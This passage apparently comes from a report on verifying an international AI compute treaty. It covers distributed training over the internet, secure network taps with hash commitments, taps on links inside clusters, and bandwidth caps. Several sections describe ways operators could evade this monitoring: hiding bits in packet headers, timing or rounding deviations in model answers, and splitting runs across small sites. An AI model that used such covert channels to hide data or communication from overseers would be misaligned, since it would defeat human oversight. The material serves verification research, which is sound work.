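Hourly updates therefore use less bandwidth on average than the week-long download of training text in the previous section, but they are sent in bursts. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* notes that DiLoCo's synchronisation still needs a lot of bandwidth when it happens. Over a 100 Gbps port, the uncompressed hourly update would take 16 seconds at full speed, followed by almost an hour with no synchronisation traffic. Several sites doing this at the same time would stand out in packet samples.

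Newer versions of DiLoCo remove the bursts, because waiting for them wastes chip time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one after every batch, while training continues. A central program merges the fragments from whichever sites are ready, so a slow or broken site does not stop the others. This design is meant to keep training going through hardware failures, but it also means that someone monitoring the network sees a fairly steady flow instead of regular bursts.

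The Google team tested this on a 12-billion-parameter model, with eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives the speed of the connections as 2–5 Gbps, which existing links between data centres can supply. The model trained about as fast as it would have in a single data centre. Conventional training over the same connections was more than ten times slower, but the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large conventional run would arrange more bandwidth beforehand.

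If the method works at the largest scale, companies will have less need for special fibre, and a verifier won't be able to take reassurance from its absence. A flow of 2–5 Gbps is also small compared with the 200–350 Gbps that Backblaze exchanges with AI clouds. The evidence so far comes from small models. Google compared model quality at sizes up to 9 billion parameters, where the new method roughly matched conventional training.

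### The largest runs over the internet

The three runs below show what these methods have achieved over modest connections. Google's run was an experiment that used its own chips, while the other two pooled chips from separate contributors.

| Run | Parameters | Chips | Exchange of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 8 minutes after every 38 minutes of training |
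| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training |
| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | 8 groups in 4 US regions | During training, at 2–5 Gbps |

Anyone with suitable chips could join the training run for Covenant-72B, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. Lidin and colleagues assumed that each participant could download at 500 Mbps and upload at 110 Mbps. The finished model's test scores are broadly similar to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The run used 1.1 trillion tokens of training data and took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold but almost half the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

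0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's claim to the record. The company says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over 1 Gbps connections, using technology developed with China Mobile. It bases its claim on the number of parameters, which does not show which run used more computing.

Covenant's participants did not need to connect to one another at all. Each uploaded its updates to storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, and the others downloaded them from there. At the stated compression, an update comes to about 2 GB, and fetching the other 19 comes to 37 GB. Spread over a 21-minute round, the downloads average 0.24 Gbps, about as much as 50 households watching high-definition video. (They would not fit through a 500 Mbps connection in 70 seconds, so either the real volume was smaller or the connections were faster.)

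If this traffic crossed an exchange that sampled one packet in 10,000, each round would yield about 130 samples of the upload and 2,500 of the downloads. The exchange would detect a flow, but it would look like ordinary cloud storage traffic. Cloudflare would have a much better view, because its records could show 20 customers fetching the same files at the same time, round after round. For a run organised like this one, requiring storage companies to report would be more useful than placing a sensor at an exchange.

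Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying problems and receiving scores, is even easier to spread over the internet. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a run in which more than 800 machines generated attempts and a smaller group used the scored results to update a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as the group updating the model. At two bytes per parameter, each new copy of the model sent to them would be 64 GB, while the attempts they sent back were text. From outside, this traffic is hard to distinguish from a company sending a finished model to its inference sites.

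### How far internet training could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4. Covenant-72B does not change that ratio. But Epoch found that the computing used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in five and a half years.

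Epoch expects training networks that run over the internet to remain behind the largest companies this decade, since those companies can afford more efficient data centres. Bandwidth is unlikely to be the obstacle, because developers have yet to combine all the ways of saving it. Collecting enough chips is harder. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch values the equipment behind Bitcoin at $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these examples, Epoch estimates that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

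A verifier has to compare training runs over the internet with the legal limit, rather than with the largest companies' runs, and they are already close to that limit. At 20-fold growth a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months and 10²⁵ in about a year. Growth may not be so smooth. In June 2026 the company Pluralis trained a model across thousands of chips, some of them from gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). That was a big increase in the number of machines, but the model had only 8 billion parameters.

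### MIRI's revised definition of a cluster

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have proposed a treaty that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, if the links between machines added up to more than 25 Gbps, or if they worked together over a network. MIRI chose 25 Gbps because it is slower than the connections inside AI hardware but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

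Low-communication training makes 25 Gbps a poor dividing line. A link of that speed could carry the uncompressed update of a 100-billion-parameter model every 64 seconds, and Google's test needed at most a fifth of that speed. The treaty would still forbid secret distributed training, because the definition includes chips that work together over any network. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) recognises that the ban would be hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

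In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a second size limit. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This matters for chips that have a lot of memory for their speed, such as Nvidia's older A100, which has the same 80 GB as an H100 but is about a third as fast. The computing limit alone would allow about 50 A100s at an unregistered site, and the memory limit reduces that to 16.

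MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and requires five times as many sites. The estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. MIRI announced them in a short summary before publishing the full report, so outsiders could not yet check the assumptions.

Each group in Covenant-72B would have had to register even under the definition's old wording, because its eight B200s have the computing power of about 18 H100s. Each group in INTELLECT-1 has eight H100s with 640 GB of memory in total, which is below both size limits. Authorities would have to discover that such groups were working together.

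MIRI gives three further reasons to expect discovery. Governments would locate most existing chips when the treaty began, staff could report secret sites under legal protection, and the United States and China could demand inspections. These reasons are more convincing for a frontier-scale run than for one just above the treaty's limit. A site with 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 18,000 such sites, close to MIRI's "tens of thousands", but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty would also ban, would need about 18.

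The number of sites matters most for the chance that a whistleblower exposes the run. If each site independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure during the run, exposure would be practically certain with 18,000 sites but less than 2% likely with 18. The true risk per site is unknown and could be much higher, but a small operation could choose its staff more carefully.

The search for existing chips has the same weakness. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. If governments found 99% of them, the remaining 157,000 would be too few for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, but 18 sites would need only about 290. The missing chips would probably have many different owners, which makes a large number harder to assemble, but someone could still gather a few hundred with little extra difficulty.

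Inspectors need a lead to choose a site. MIRI hopes that traffic from one site would lead them to the rest, though it admits that an operator could disguise the connections. In a run organised like Covenant-72B, the traffic would lead them first to the storage company. They would then need the company's records, which they could get quickly only if the company was in a country that had joined the treaty.

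## How can a data centre's outside connections be recorded without exposing secrets?

At a known data centre, a tap on the cables leaving the building can capture everything the site sends out, whichever route the data takes afterwards. But this traffic includes customers' conversations, the operator's software and sometimes whole models, which no company would let a rival government read.

The proposed solution is to record a fingerprint of all the traffic and examine the data itself only in small random samples, inside a facility that releases only the result. Most of the published engineering work comes from Naci Cankaya and a few collaborators, including a research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, and a conference paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Because the two share an author, agreement between them is not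 independent confirmation.

### From the copy to the challenge

The fingerprint is a hash, which a standard formula computes from the data. One common formula, SHA-256, turns any input into 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the data, or to find other data with the same hash.

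An operator can therefore commit to a record without showing it to anyone. The procedure has six steps:

1. The operator declares what the site is doing, including which models and software it runs.
2. The tap copies the traffic crossing the boundary.
3. The tap adds the time, hashes the contents and signs the result.
4. The verifier receives and stores the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data.
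5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them.
6. The operator sends that data to a separate verification facility, which hashes it again, re-runs the declared work to see whether it produces the same output, and reports the result.

The operator can't predict which records the verifier will pick, and can't swap in different data afterwards because the hash would no longer match. The verifier holds only a long list of hashes, which mean nothing without the data.

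The operator also needs an index showing which prompts and answers each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token of a model's answer. If the first customer's answer is 120 tokens and the next is 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To meet a challenge on that hash, the operator looks up both prompts and both answers and sends them to the facility, which rebuilds the same 150 packets.

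Choosing how many packets each hash covers means balancing storage against the work of checking. Hashing every packet separately takes the most storage but keeps each check small. A single hash for a whole month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean re-running a month of work.

Small groups also weaken secrecy. If a hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a machine as fast as a specialised Bitcoin miner could make 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month, enough to recover almost any run of fewer than seven tokens if each token has about 1,000 plausible successors. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing 100 packets together. Hashing 100 packets together is safer, because a verifier could use a language model to try the most likely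 wordings first and recover predictable text in far fewer guesses.

Nobody has built the verification facility yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together, so that neither can get at the other's data. It suggests having several in different countries, in case a result becomes politically contentious.

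### How many records to check

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records at random. Each record checked is true with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* are true with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If one record in 1,000 is false and the verifier checks 3,200, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching at least one.

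The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so the same 3,200 checks work as well at a huge site as at a small one. But 0.1% of a huge site's traffic is a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips could send out 1.26 million terabytes of answers a year. 0.1% of that would equal more than 1,500 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, at 0.8 TB each.

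A single copy would make up less than a millionth of the year's traffic, and 3,200 checks would have a 0.2% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the verifier needs about 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the copy's share of the traffic, or 4.7 million here. That is still feasible, because if each check meant re-running 5,000 tokens, the year's checks would cover only about as many tokens as the site outputs in two minutes.

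Honest mistakes could be a bigger problem than the cost. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a failed match doesn't reveal its cause, which could be cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If one honest record in a million failed by accident, 4.7 million checks a year would produce about five false alarms. At one in 10,000, they would produce 470, and any real violation would be easy to dismiss as another malfunction. The post argues that the two sides must test the system to find the typical errors and their causes before they rely on it.

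### The Secure Gateway Device

If a tap only copies and hashes traffic, the operator might hide information in parts the hashes don't cover, and each side might suspect the other of tampering with the tap. Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device to address both problems.

Requests to a data centre usually arrive encrypted. A gateway decrypts them, and the internal network passes them to the chips. Answers take the same route in reverse. The device sits between the gateway and the internal network, where it can hash the readable contents, which the operator can store and reproduce. Hashing the encrypted version is more awkward because encryption adds fresh random values to every session, and the operator could not reproduce the hash if it lost any of them.

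The two publications differ on where decryption usually happens. The research note says it often happens at the provider's edge sites, so the traffic is already readable when it reaches the building. If an operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device can hash the encrypted data, as long as the operator saves the keys for the verification facility to use. This fails if the hardware hides the keys even from the operator, as it does with some of Nvidia's newer security features. The research note says that most leading AI systems still run on unencrypted internal networks, but that Nvidia's plans will make the problem more common.

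The device then overwrites the packet header fields that the sender can choose, such as certain port numbers, because they could carry a hidden message. The hashes would not reveal it, because they cover only the contents. Even one hidden bit per connection, at 1,000 connections a second, adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The device keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right machine. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message. A delay of 10 milliseconds makes little difference to a chatbot that needs 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token.

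The new header values have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connections. But if either side chose them alone, it could use them to send messages. The two sides generate them jointly, using a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a random number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. As long as at least one side chose at random, the result is random, and neither side can control it. The device prepares these numbers in bulk, so packets don't have to wait for them.

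The hashes travel to the verifier on a separate optical fibre. A splitter on this fibre, a passive piece of glass with no software or electronics, sends part of the light to the operator, so the operator gets a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator also has the original data, so it can recompute every hash and confirm that the fibre carries nothing else. Other optical parts let light through in only one direction, so the operator can monitor the verifier's fibre but cannot change what it carries.

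### Why no chip needs both sides' trust

The splitters let each side use its own chips and check the other's. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and the operator checks its output. The operator supplies a component that sends the hashes out at regular intervals, so that their timing can't leak anything. The verifier uses another splitter to check that this component has not altered the hashes. Both sides can see whether the device wrote the agreed random numbers into the headers.

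A malicious hash processor could still send the verifier 32 bytes of stolen data in place of a hash. The operator would notice the mismatch only after those bytes were sent, but could then disconnect the line. The splitters limit how much a bad component can leak before the other side detects it.

The alternative would be a chip that both sides trust, but there are good reasons to doubt that anyone could make one. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya describes how researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed. Harack and colleagues add that the known methods of fully mapping an advanced chip destroy it, and that nobody can prove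 a second chip is identical to the one destroyed.

MIRI's system overview, also by Cankaya, applies the same principle throughout by keeping the components that each side must trust as simple as possible and separate from the powerful machines that re-run the work.

Stock exchanges already use similar hardware. Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, has dozens of devices that record trading traffic with very precise timestamps. They use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture. This makes sabotage at the factory harder, because the saboteur doesn't know what the circuits will be. Some traders try to hide what they are doing, and European and American financial rules require accurate records of this kind. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA-based network card approved for German, EU and NATO networks that carry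 information classified as secret.

These examples show that such equipment is fast and reliable enough for work where mistakes have serious consequences, but not that two hostile governments could share it. According to the research note, existing devices for cleaning headers are designed for settings where one party is in charge and everyone trusts it.

### What the taps and the storage would cost

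The research note bases its traffic estimate on a standard unit of 32 servers with 256 Nvidia chips in total. At speeds published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, 26 of the servers could generate about 385,000 tokens a second, while the other six process incoming prompts. A chatbot service that sends each token separately adds formatting that brings each one to about 250 bytes. The unit therefore sends out about 96 million bytes a second, or 0.77 Gbps, which an inexpensive 10 Gbps network card could handle.

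A site with 200,000 chips has about 780 of these units and would send out 600 Gbps. There are no public figures on what else leaves such a site, so the note multiplies the estimate by 100, to 60 Tbps. Recording that much traffic would take 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. This would add about 0.01% to the cost of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre that uses these units and cost about $9.3 billion.

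This price covers only parts, not engineering, guards, inspections, the verification facility or storage. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a 100,000-chip site would need 45,000 large hard drives to keep a year of traffic, costing about €22.5 million. That is more than 20 times the price of the taps for a site twice the size. The verifier would need another 200,000 TB for the hashes if the device hashed every packet separately, or 2,000 TB if it hashed them in groups of 100. Even so, storage would cost less than 1% of the data centre, and less wasteful formatting could greatly reduce it.

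Traffic and storage costs are much higher if the site is training a model together with other sites. In Epoch AI's hypothetical network of 23 sites, each link carries an average of 240 Tbps, four times the research note's inflated estimate. More FPGAs could hash that traffic for a few million dollars, but storing a year of it, at the same price per drive, would cost about €17 billion per link.

In a LessWrong discussion of MIRI's overview, a commenter who supports the approach calls training across several data centres a "tricky edge case", because of the bandwidth and because the cables between sites are hard to secure. The commenter expects future data centres to be large enough that companies won't need to do this, though Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta suggests otherwise. For linked campuses, a verifier would probably have to settle for random samples of the traffic.

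### Sealing the building

A tap is useful only if no data can bypass it. Harack and colleagues use the term "digital perimeter" for a boundary that no data can cross unnoticed, and describe several ways to create one. The strictest is to cut all connections and deliver encrypted files by hand. A site that has to stay online could hash all its traffic, as the Secure Gateway Device does. It could also use keys from both sides to encrypt everything that leaves, so that neither side can read a copy without the other's consent. A site can use both methods together.

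All these methods require the operator to prove that no other connection exists. Checking the main internet cables is fairly easy. It is much harder to show that nothing else in a building full of electronics can transmit a signal, and that nobody can bring in a device that can. Harack and colleagues note that this is getting harder as radio equipment and drones become smaller.

Under one proposal, inspectors would examine the whole site at the start and return when the operator replaces equipment, as well as for random and surprise visits. Between visits, cameras and other sensors would monitor for tampering without recording what the chips compute. Nuclear inspectors have used similar methods for decades. But operators of large data centres constantly replace failed parts, and every delivery is a chance to smuggle something in.

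Electronic equipment also gives off unintended signals. In one of the fastest laboratory demonstrations, according to the research note, radio waves from a computer's memory carried about 1,000 bits a second over 3 metres. At that speed, transmitting a 1 TB model would take about 250 years. An ordinary 10 Gbps cable that inspectors overlooked could transmit it in 13 minutes, so it would be a much greater danger than unintended signals.

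### Hidden data in ordinary answers

Even in a perfectly sealed building, some information could leave hidden in legitimate traffic. The amount depends mainly on how precisely the verification facility can repeat a model's computations.

AI chips don't always produce identical results from identical inputs, because they round their numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Occasionally this changes the word the model outputs. The facility therefore has to accept small deviations, and an operator could use this tolerance to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second.

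The research note arrives at a far lower figure of around 100 bits a second. It argues that the facility can work out what the answers should have been, and that strict formatting rules can limit whatever it can't reproduce, such as temperature readings. The difference matters a great deal for a 1 TB model:

| Possible leak | Estimated speed | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations in model answers, worst case | 40 million bits per second | 2.3 days |
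| All hidden channels, with strict rules | 100 bits per second | 2,500 years |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | Over 20 million years |

The worst case assumes that the site runs at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer. The lower estimate is an informed guess made without data on the traffic of a real AI site. The research note calls this traffic the most important unknown in deciding whether taps on outside traffic are enough by themselves.

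The best remedy would be to make the computation exactly repeatable. According to Cankaya and colleagues, many systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and group of requests processed together are the same. DeepSeek has published software that does this for a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed. A treaty could require operators to use such software and log the necessary settings. The facility would then need the same type of chip, or a program that imitates it exactly.

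The Secure Gateway Device does not limit hidden messages in incoming traffic. Users can write whatever they like in a prompt, so an operator could hide instructions for undeclared work there. The design relies on stopping the results of that work from leaving the data centre.

### What left the building and what ran inside it

The tap records the data that left the building, and the verifier has to infer from it what the chips computed. If the declared work accounts for all of that data, the results of any undeclared work are still inside the building.

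This reasoning works well for an operator who wants to train a model secretly and use it elsewhere. The finished model is a large file, and a site that claims to do only inference has no obvious reason to send one out. The reasoning works less well if the model stays in the building and the operator needs only short answers from it. A plan or a piece of code may be a few thousand bytes long, and even a connection of 100 bits a second could send that within minutes. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their device can't rule this out. Harack and colleagues also warn that a digital perimeter is not enough on its own.

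The verifier can narrow the gap by using the recorded traffic to estimate roughly how busy the chips were, since every answer takes a certain amount of computing. If declared work filled all the chips' time, none was left for a secret training run. But the estimate would have to be very accurate. At a site with 200,000 H100s, 5% of capacity left unexplained is equivalent to 10,000 chips, enough to reach the EU's threshold in 29 days. Few sites run at full capacity all the time, and outside traffic doesn't show whether the remaining chips are idle or training in secret. Taps on the internal network could help to distinguish the two.

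The method also suits inference better than training. Cankaya and colleagues based their calculations on chatbots answering outside customers. A declared training run may send out very little for months, so checking it would require re-running parts of it from stored data and saved copies of the model.

### Prototypes

When Cankaya and colleagues published their paper in 2026, they had only simulated the Secure Gateway Device in software. The simulation ran at about 39 Mbps, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100 Gbps link. They point out that other researchers have built header-cleaning devices that run at 100 Gbps, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

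Work on hardware has since begun. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026) that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running the work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing operates a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers in the field have mostly agreed on a first version of this approach, with add-on devices in the data centre and a separate facility for the checks.

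Amodo's pilot could provide the first measurements of how often an honest operator's records fail to match and how much leeway to allow in the re-runs. A single rack can't show whether inspectors could seal a building with 200,000 chips, or what normally passes through its outside connections. A large operator would have to let researchers put a tap on a working site to find that out.

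## What does traffic inside the cluster reveal?

The networks inside a data centre carry the intermediate results of the computation, so tapping them could show whether chips are idle or secretly training. But these networks are much harder to record than the outside connections because they carry far more data.

### The networks inside a data centre

AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes three layers of networking. A front-end network brings in requests and instructions, a "scale-up" network joins nearby chips so tightly that they work as one, and a "scale-out" network links racks and buildings. Many data centres also have a separate storage network, but in some it shares switches with the front-end network.

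Chips in the same rack usually communicate over copper cables, which work well up to 3–5 metres. Longer links use optical fibre, often at 400 or 800 Gbps. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the copper network in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks can carry 130 terabytes a second. That is about five times the combined traffic that Kirci and colleagues measured at 472 internet exchanges.

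A model processes its input in a series of layers. Gradients are the corrections that the chips calculate for each parameter during training.

| Links | What training sends | What inference sends |
|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | Partial results, several times per layer | Partial results, several times per layer |
| Between racks | Gradients for every batch, and intermediate results if the model spans several racks | Little between separate copies of the model, but sometimes the stored context of a conversation |
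| To storage | Training data in one direction, saved copies of the model in the other | The model at start-up, and sometimes stored context |

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the traffic for a small model with about 128 million parameters on eight chips. If every chip holds a full copy of the model, the chips pool 256 MB of gradients once per batch of 524,288 tokens. They usually pass pieces around a ring, so each chip sends about 450 MB. If each chip holds a few of the layers, neighbouring chips exchange about 1.6 GB of intermediate results over the same batch. If every layer is split across all the chips, they combine about 39 GB of partial results.

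Chips that share a layer are therefore usually in the same machine, and the slower links between machines carry the other two kinds of traffic. Large training runs combine all three. The gradients arrive in short, regular bursts, like those between linked campuses. Separate copies of a model don't need to exchange gradients during inference, so gradient traffic is the clearest sign of training.

A tap captures the traffic on its own level of the network and anything passing through to higher levels, but misses traffic that stays on lower levels. A tap between racks would therefore capture the gradients but not the partial results that stay inside each rack.

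### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because generating attempts is inference and learning from the scores is training. The attempts go to the training chips and each new version of the model goes back to the generating chips, as in INTELLECT-2. If several machines share the training, they also have to exchange gradients or similar updates with one another, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out.

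The location of the chips affects what a tap would capture. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports moving 27 GB of parameters between chips over Nvidia's short-range links in 0.019 seconds, and a tap between racks would miss such a transfer. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate groups of chips for training and generation, with a fast connection that carries each new version of the model. In public clouds, the generating machines may be reachable only through the slower front-end network, according to *RLBoost* (2025). In that case, a verifier who tapped only the links between training machines would miss the new versions.

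An ordinary inference service loads a model and keeps using it, so chips that receive new versions of the model at short intervals are probably part of a training run.

However, these transfers are getting smaller. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that in models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of the parameters stay the same from one version to the next, because most changes are too small to survive rounding to 16 bits. Sending only the changes, in compressed form, cuts the traffic by a factor of 60 to 101 and still gives the generating chips an exact copy. For the largest model, this reduces the transfer from 1.3 TB to 13–22 GB.

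### Optical taps and random samples

Glass splitters like those in the Secure Gateway Device could also copy the traffic on internal fibres. Diverting 5–10% of the light adds no delay, but it weakens the signal, and some links have little signal to spare. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* cites measurements from Meta's data centres which suggest that even a 10% split would cause more links to fail. A brief failure can interrupt a training job that depends on thousands of chips.

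Splitting the light is easier than storing the data it carries. Baker and colleagues estimate that recording everything at a single tap would fill a 1 TB drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Even fingerprinting the traffic by hashing it takes a lot of equipment. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports bench tests on a 400 Gbps link. A 32-core server processor could hash the traffic at full speed if the packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but a specialised network card managed only about 162 Gbps. Hashing with server processors would therefore take roughly one server per link. The research note's standard unit of 256 chips has 256 links to other units, so it would need 256 extra servers to monitor the 32 that do the AI work. Amodo has yet to test FPGAs, which would take up less space.

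The research note therefore proposes putting a splitter on every link between units but recording only one link at a time, selected at random by an optical switch. One unit's links can carry about 205 Tbps in total. A 0.01% sample would be about 20 Gbps, which a single FPGA could process.

Small samples are useful because a set of gradients depends on the model and on every token in the batch, so it identifies one step of one run. The operator would label each transfer with the job, layer and training step. The verifier could then re-run that step from a saved copy of the model and compare the results. If 5% of the traffic came from undeclared work, 60 random samples would have a 95% chance of including some of it.

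The comparison is harder than with outside traffic, because rounding differences that only occasionally change a model's answer show up directly in the gradients, which would stop the hashes from matching. The research note suggests that the taps could store the sampled data itself, but the operator would then have more secrets to protect. According to Baker and colleagues, proving from captured data that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem. The 95% is therefore the chance of capturing undeclared work, and the chance of recognising it could be lower.

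### Storage links and the price of taps

Storage links are easier to record because they carry little traffic most of the time. DeepSeek's storage system averages about 3 GB per second and peaks at 40. Several units could therefore share the same hashing equipment, as long as the operator didn't run all the storage links at full speed at once. The verifier could then hash all the storage traffic instead of sampling it.

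A storage tap would help to show which datasets the chips read, which models they loaded and when they saved a copy of a model. It would therefore help to detect secret training, which needs data and normally involves saving progress. It could also help to detect an undeclared model, but not extra use of a declared one.

The research note estimates that the parts needed to tap storage links would cost 0.3–0.5% of the data centre's total cost, and those for the optical links between chips 0.2–1.5%. The 0.2% figure covers only chip links between units, at about $25,000 per $12 million unit. Tapping links inside a unit can cost more because many use a cheaper type of fibre that is unsuitable for splitters, and the operator would have to replace the equipment at both ends. An appendix gives 0.6–0.75% for storage taps, but the parts it lists add up to that much only if some of the storage links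 also need replacing.

At Colossus 1, these percentages come to $28–47 million for storage taps and $19–140 million for taps on the chip links, compared with less than $1 million for the outside connections.

Supply could be a bigger obstacle than money. Equipping 100 million H100-equivalents, the note's figure for the world's stock by 2027, would require about 390,000 optical switches. Manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast puts production at a little over 50,000 in 2029. The note proposes starting with outside connections, adding storage taps within about a year, and tapping the chip links over several years.

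### Copper racks and TPU pods

Optical splitters don't work on copper. A copper tap has to receive the electrical signal, reconstruct it and send it on. One option is to modify the switch inside the rack, which only its manufacturer could do. The other is to put a repeater in the cable, which adds a delay of about 60 billionths of a second at each hop and would also need changes by its manufacturer. According to the research note, either option would probably be expensive and take at least a year to reach production.

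This blind spot is growing because manufacturers are connecting more chips with copper. Nvidia's current racks join 72 chips, and the company plans a version with 576. According to the research note, one of these racks could train a model that counted as frontier in April 2026. The planned chips are much faster than H100s, but even 576 H100s running at 40% of peak would take only 51 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the treaty that MIRI's researchers propose.

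Google's AI chips, called TPUs, are an even bigger problem because more than 9,000 of them can work together in one "pod". A whole frontier training run could take place inside a pod, without any traffic crossing a tap between pods. If each chip did only as much work as an H100, a pod of 9,000 would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 32 days.

Pods use optical fibre as well as copper, but they are still hard to tap. Google sends light in both directions along the same fibre, and its optical switches use up most of the signal strength that a splitter would need. A verifier would have to rely on storage and outside taps, or develop new equipment for the pods.

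### Capping the bandwidth between groups of chips

Another approach is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Each group would keep its fast internal links, but its connection to other groups would be fast enough only for inference. The verifier would not need to read the traffic.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates a possible bandwidth limit for groups of 128 H100s, using Llama 3.1-405B as the example. In ordinary training, a group has to send about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second, and receive the same amount. For inference, the paper estimates that a group processes up to 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB per second, about 1.5 million times less than in training.

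The gap is smaller for training methods that synchronise rarely. Scher and Thiergart assumed that developers could send updates 100 times less often and make each one 100 times smaller. Training would then need about 13 MB per second. They suggest a cap of 1 Mbps (125 KB per second), which is just enough for inference but would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* casts doubt on such limits because research at Google DeepMind has already cut the bandwidth that training needs by a factor of 100. Scher and Thiergart's calculation allows for a 10,000-fold reduction. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant downloaded 37 GB in every 21-minute round. At 1 Mbps, each of those downloads would still have taken more than three days, making the run over 200 times slower. Better methods would reduce this slowdown, and a verifier could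 not lower the cap much in response without also slowing inference, unless operators compressed the text.

A permanent cap would also make the chips nearly useless, since loading Llama 3.1-405B through it would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that would allow fast transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The model would then load in 16 seconds at 400 Gbps. Inspectors and cameras would be needed to check the switch's position, and each group might need shielding against radio signals.

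### MIRI's prototype

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on real hardware in a project that Scher supervised. They used two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, connected by a 100 Gbps link. Software on each machine measured the traffic every 15 seconds and raised an alarm if it stayed above 1 MB per second. That limit is eight times as high as the one Scher and Thiergart suggested.

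| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
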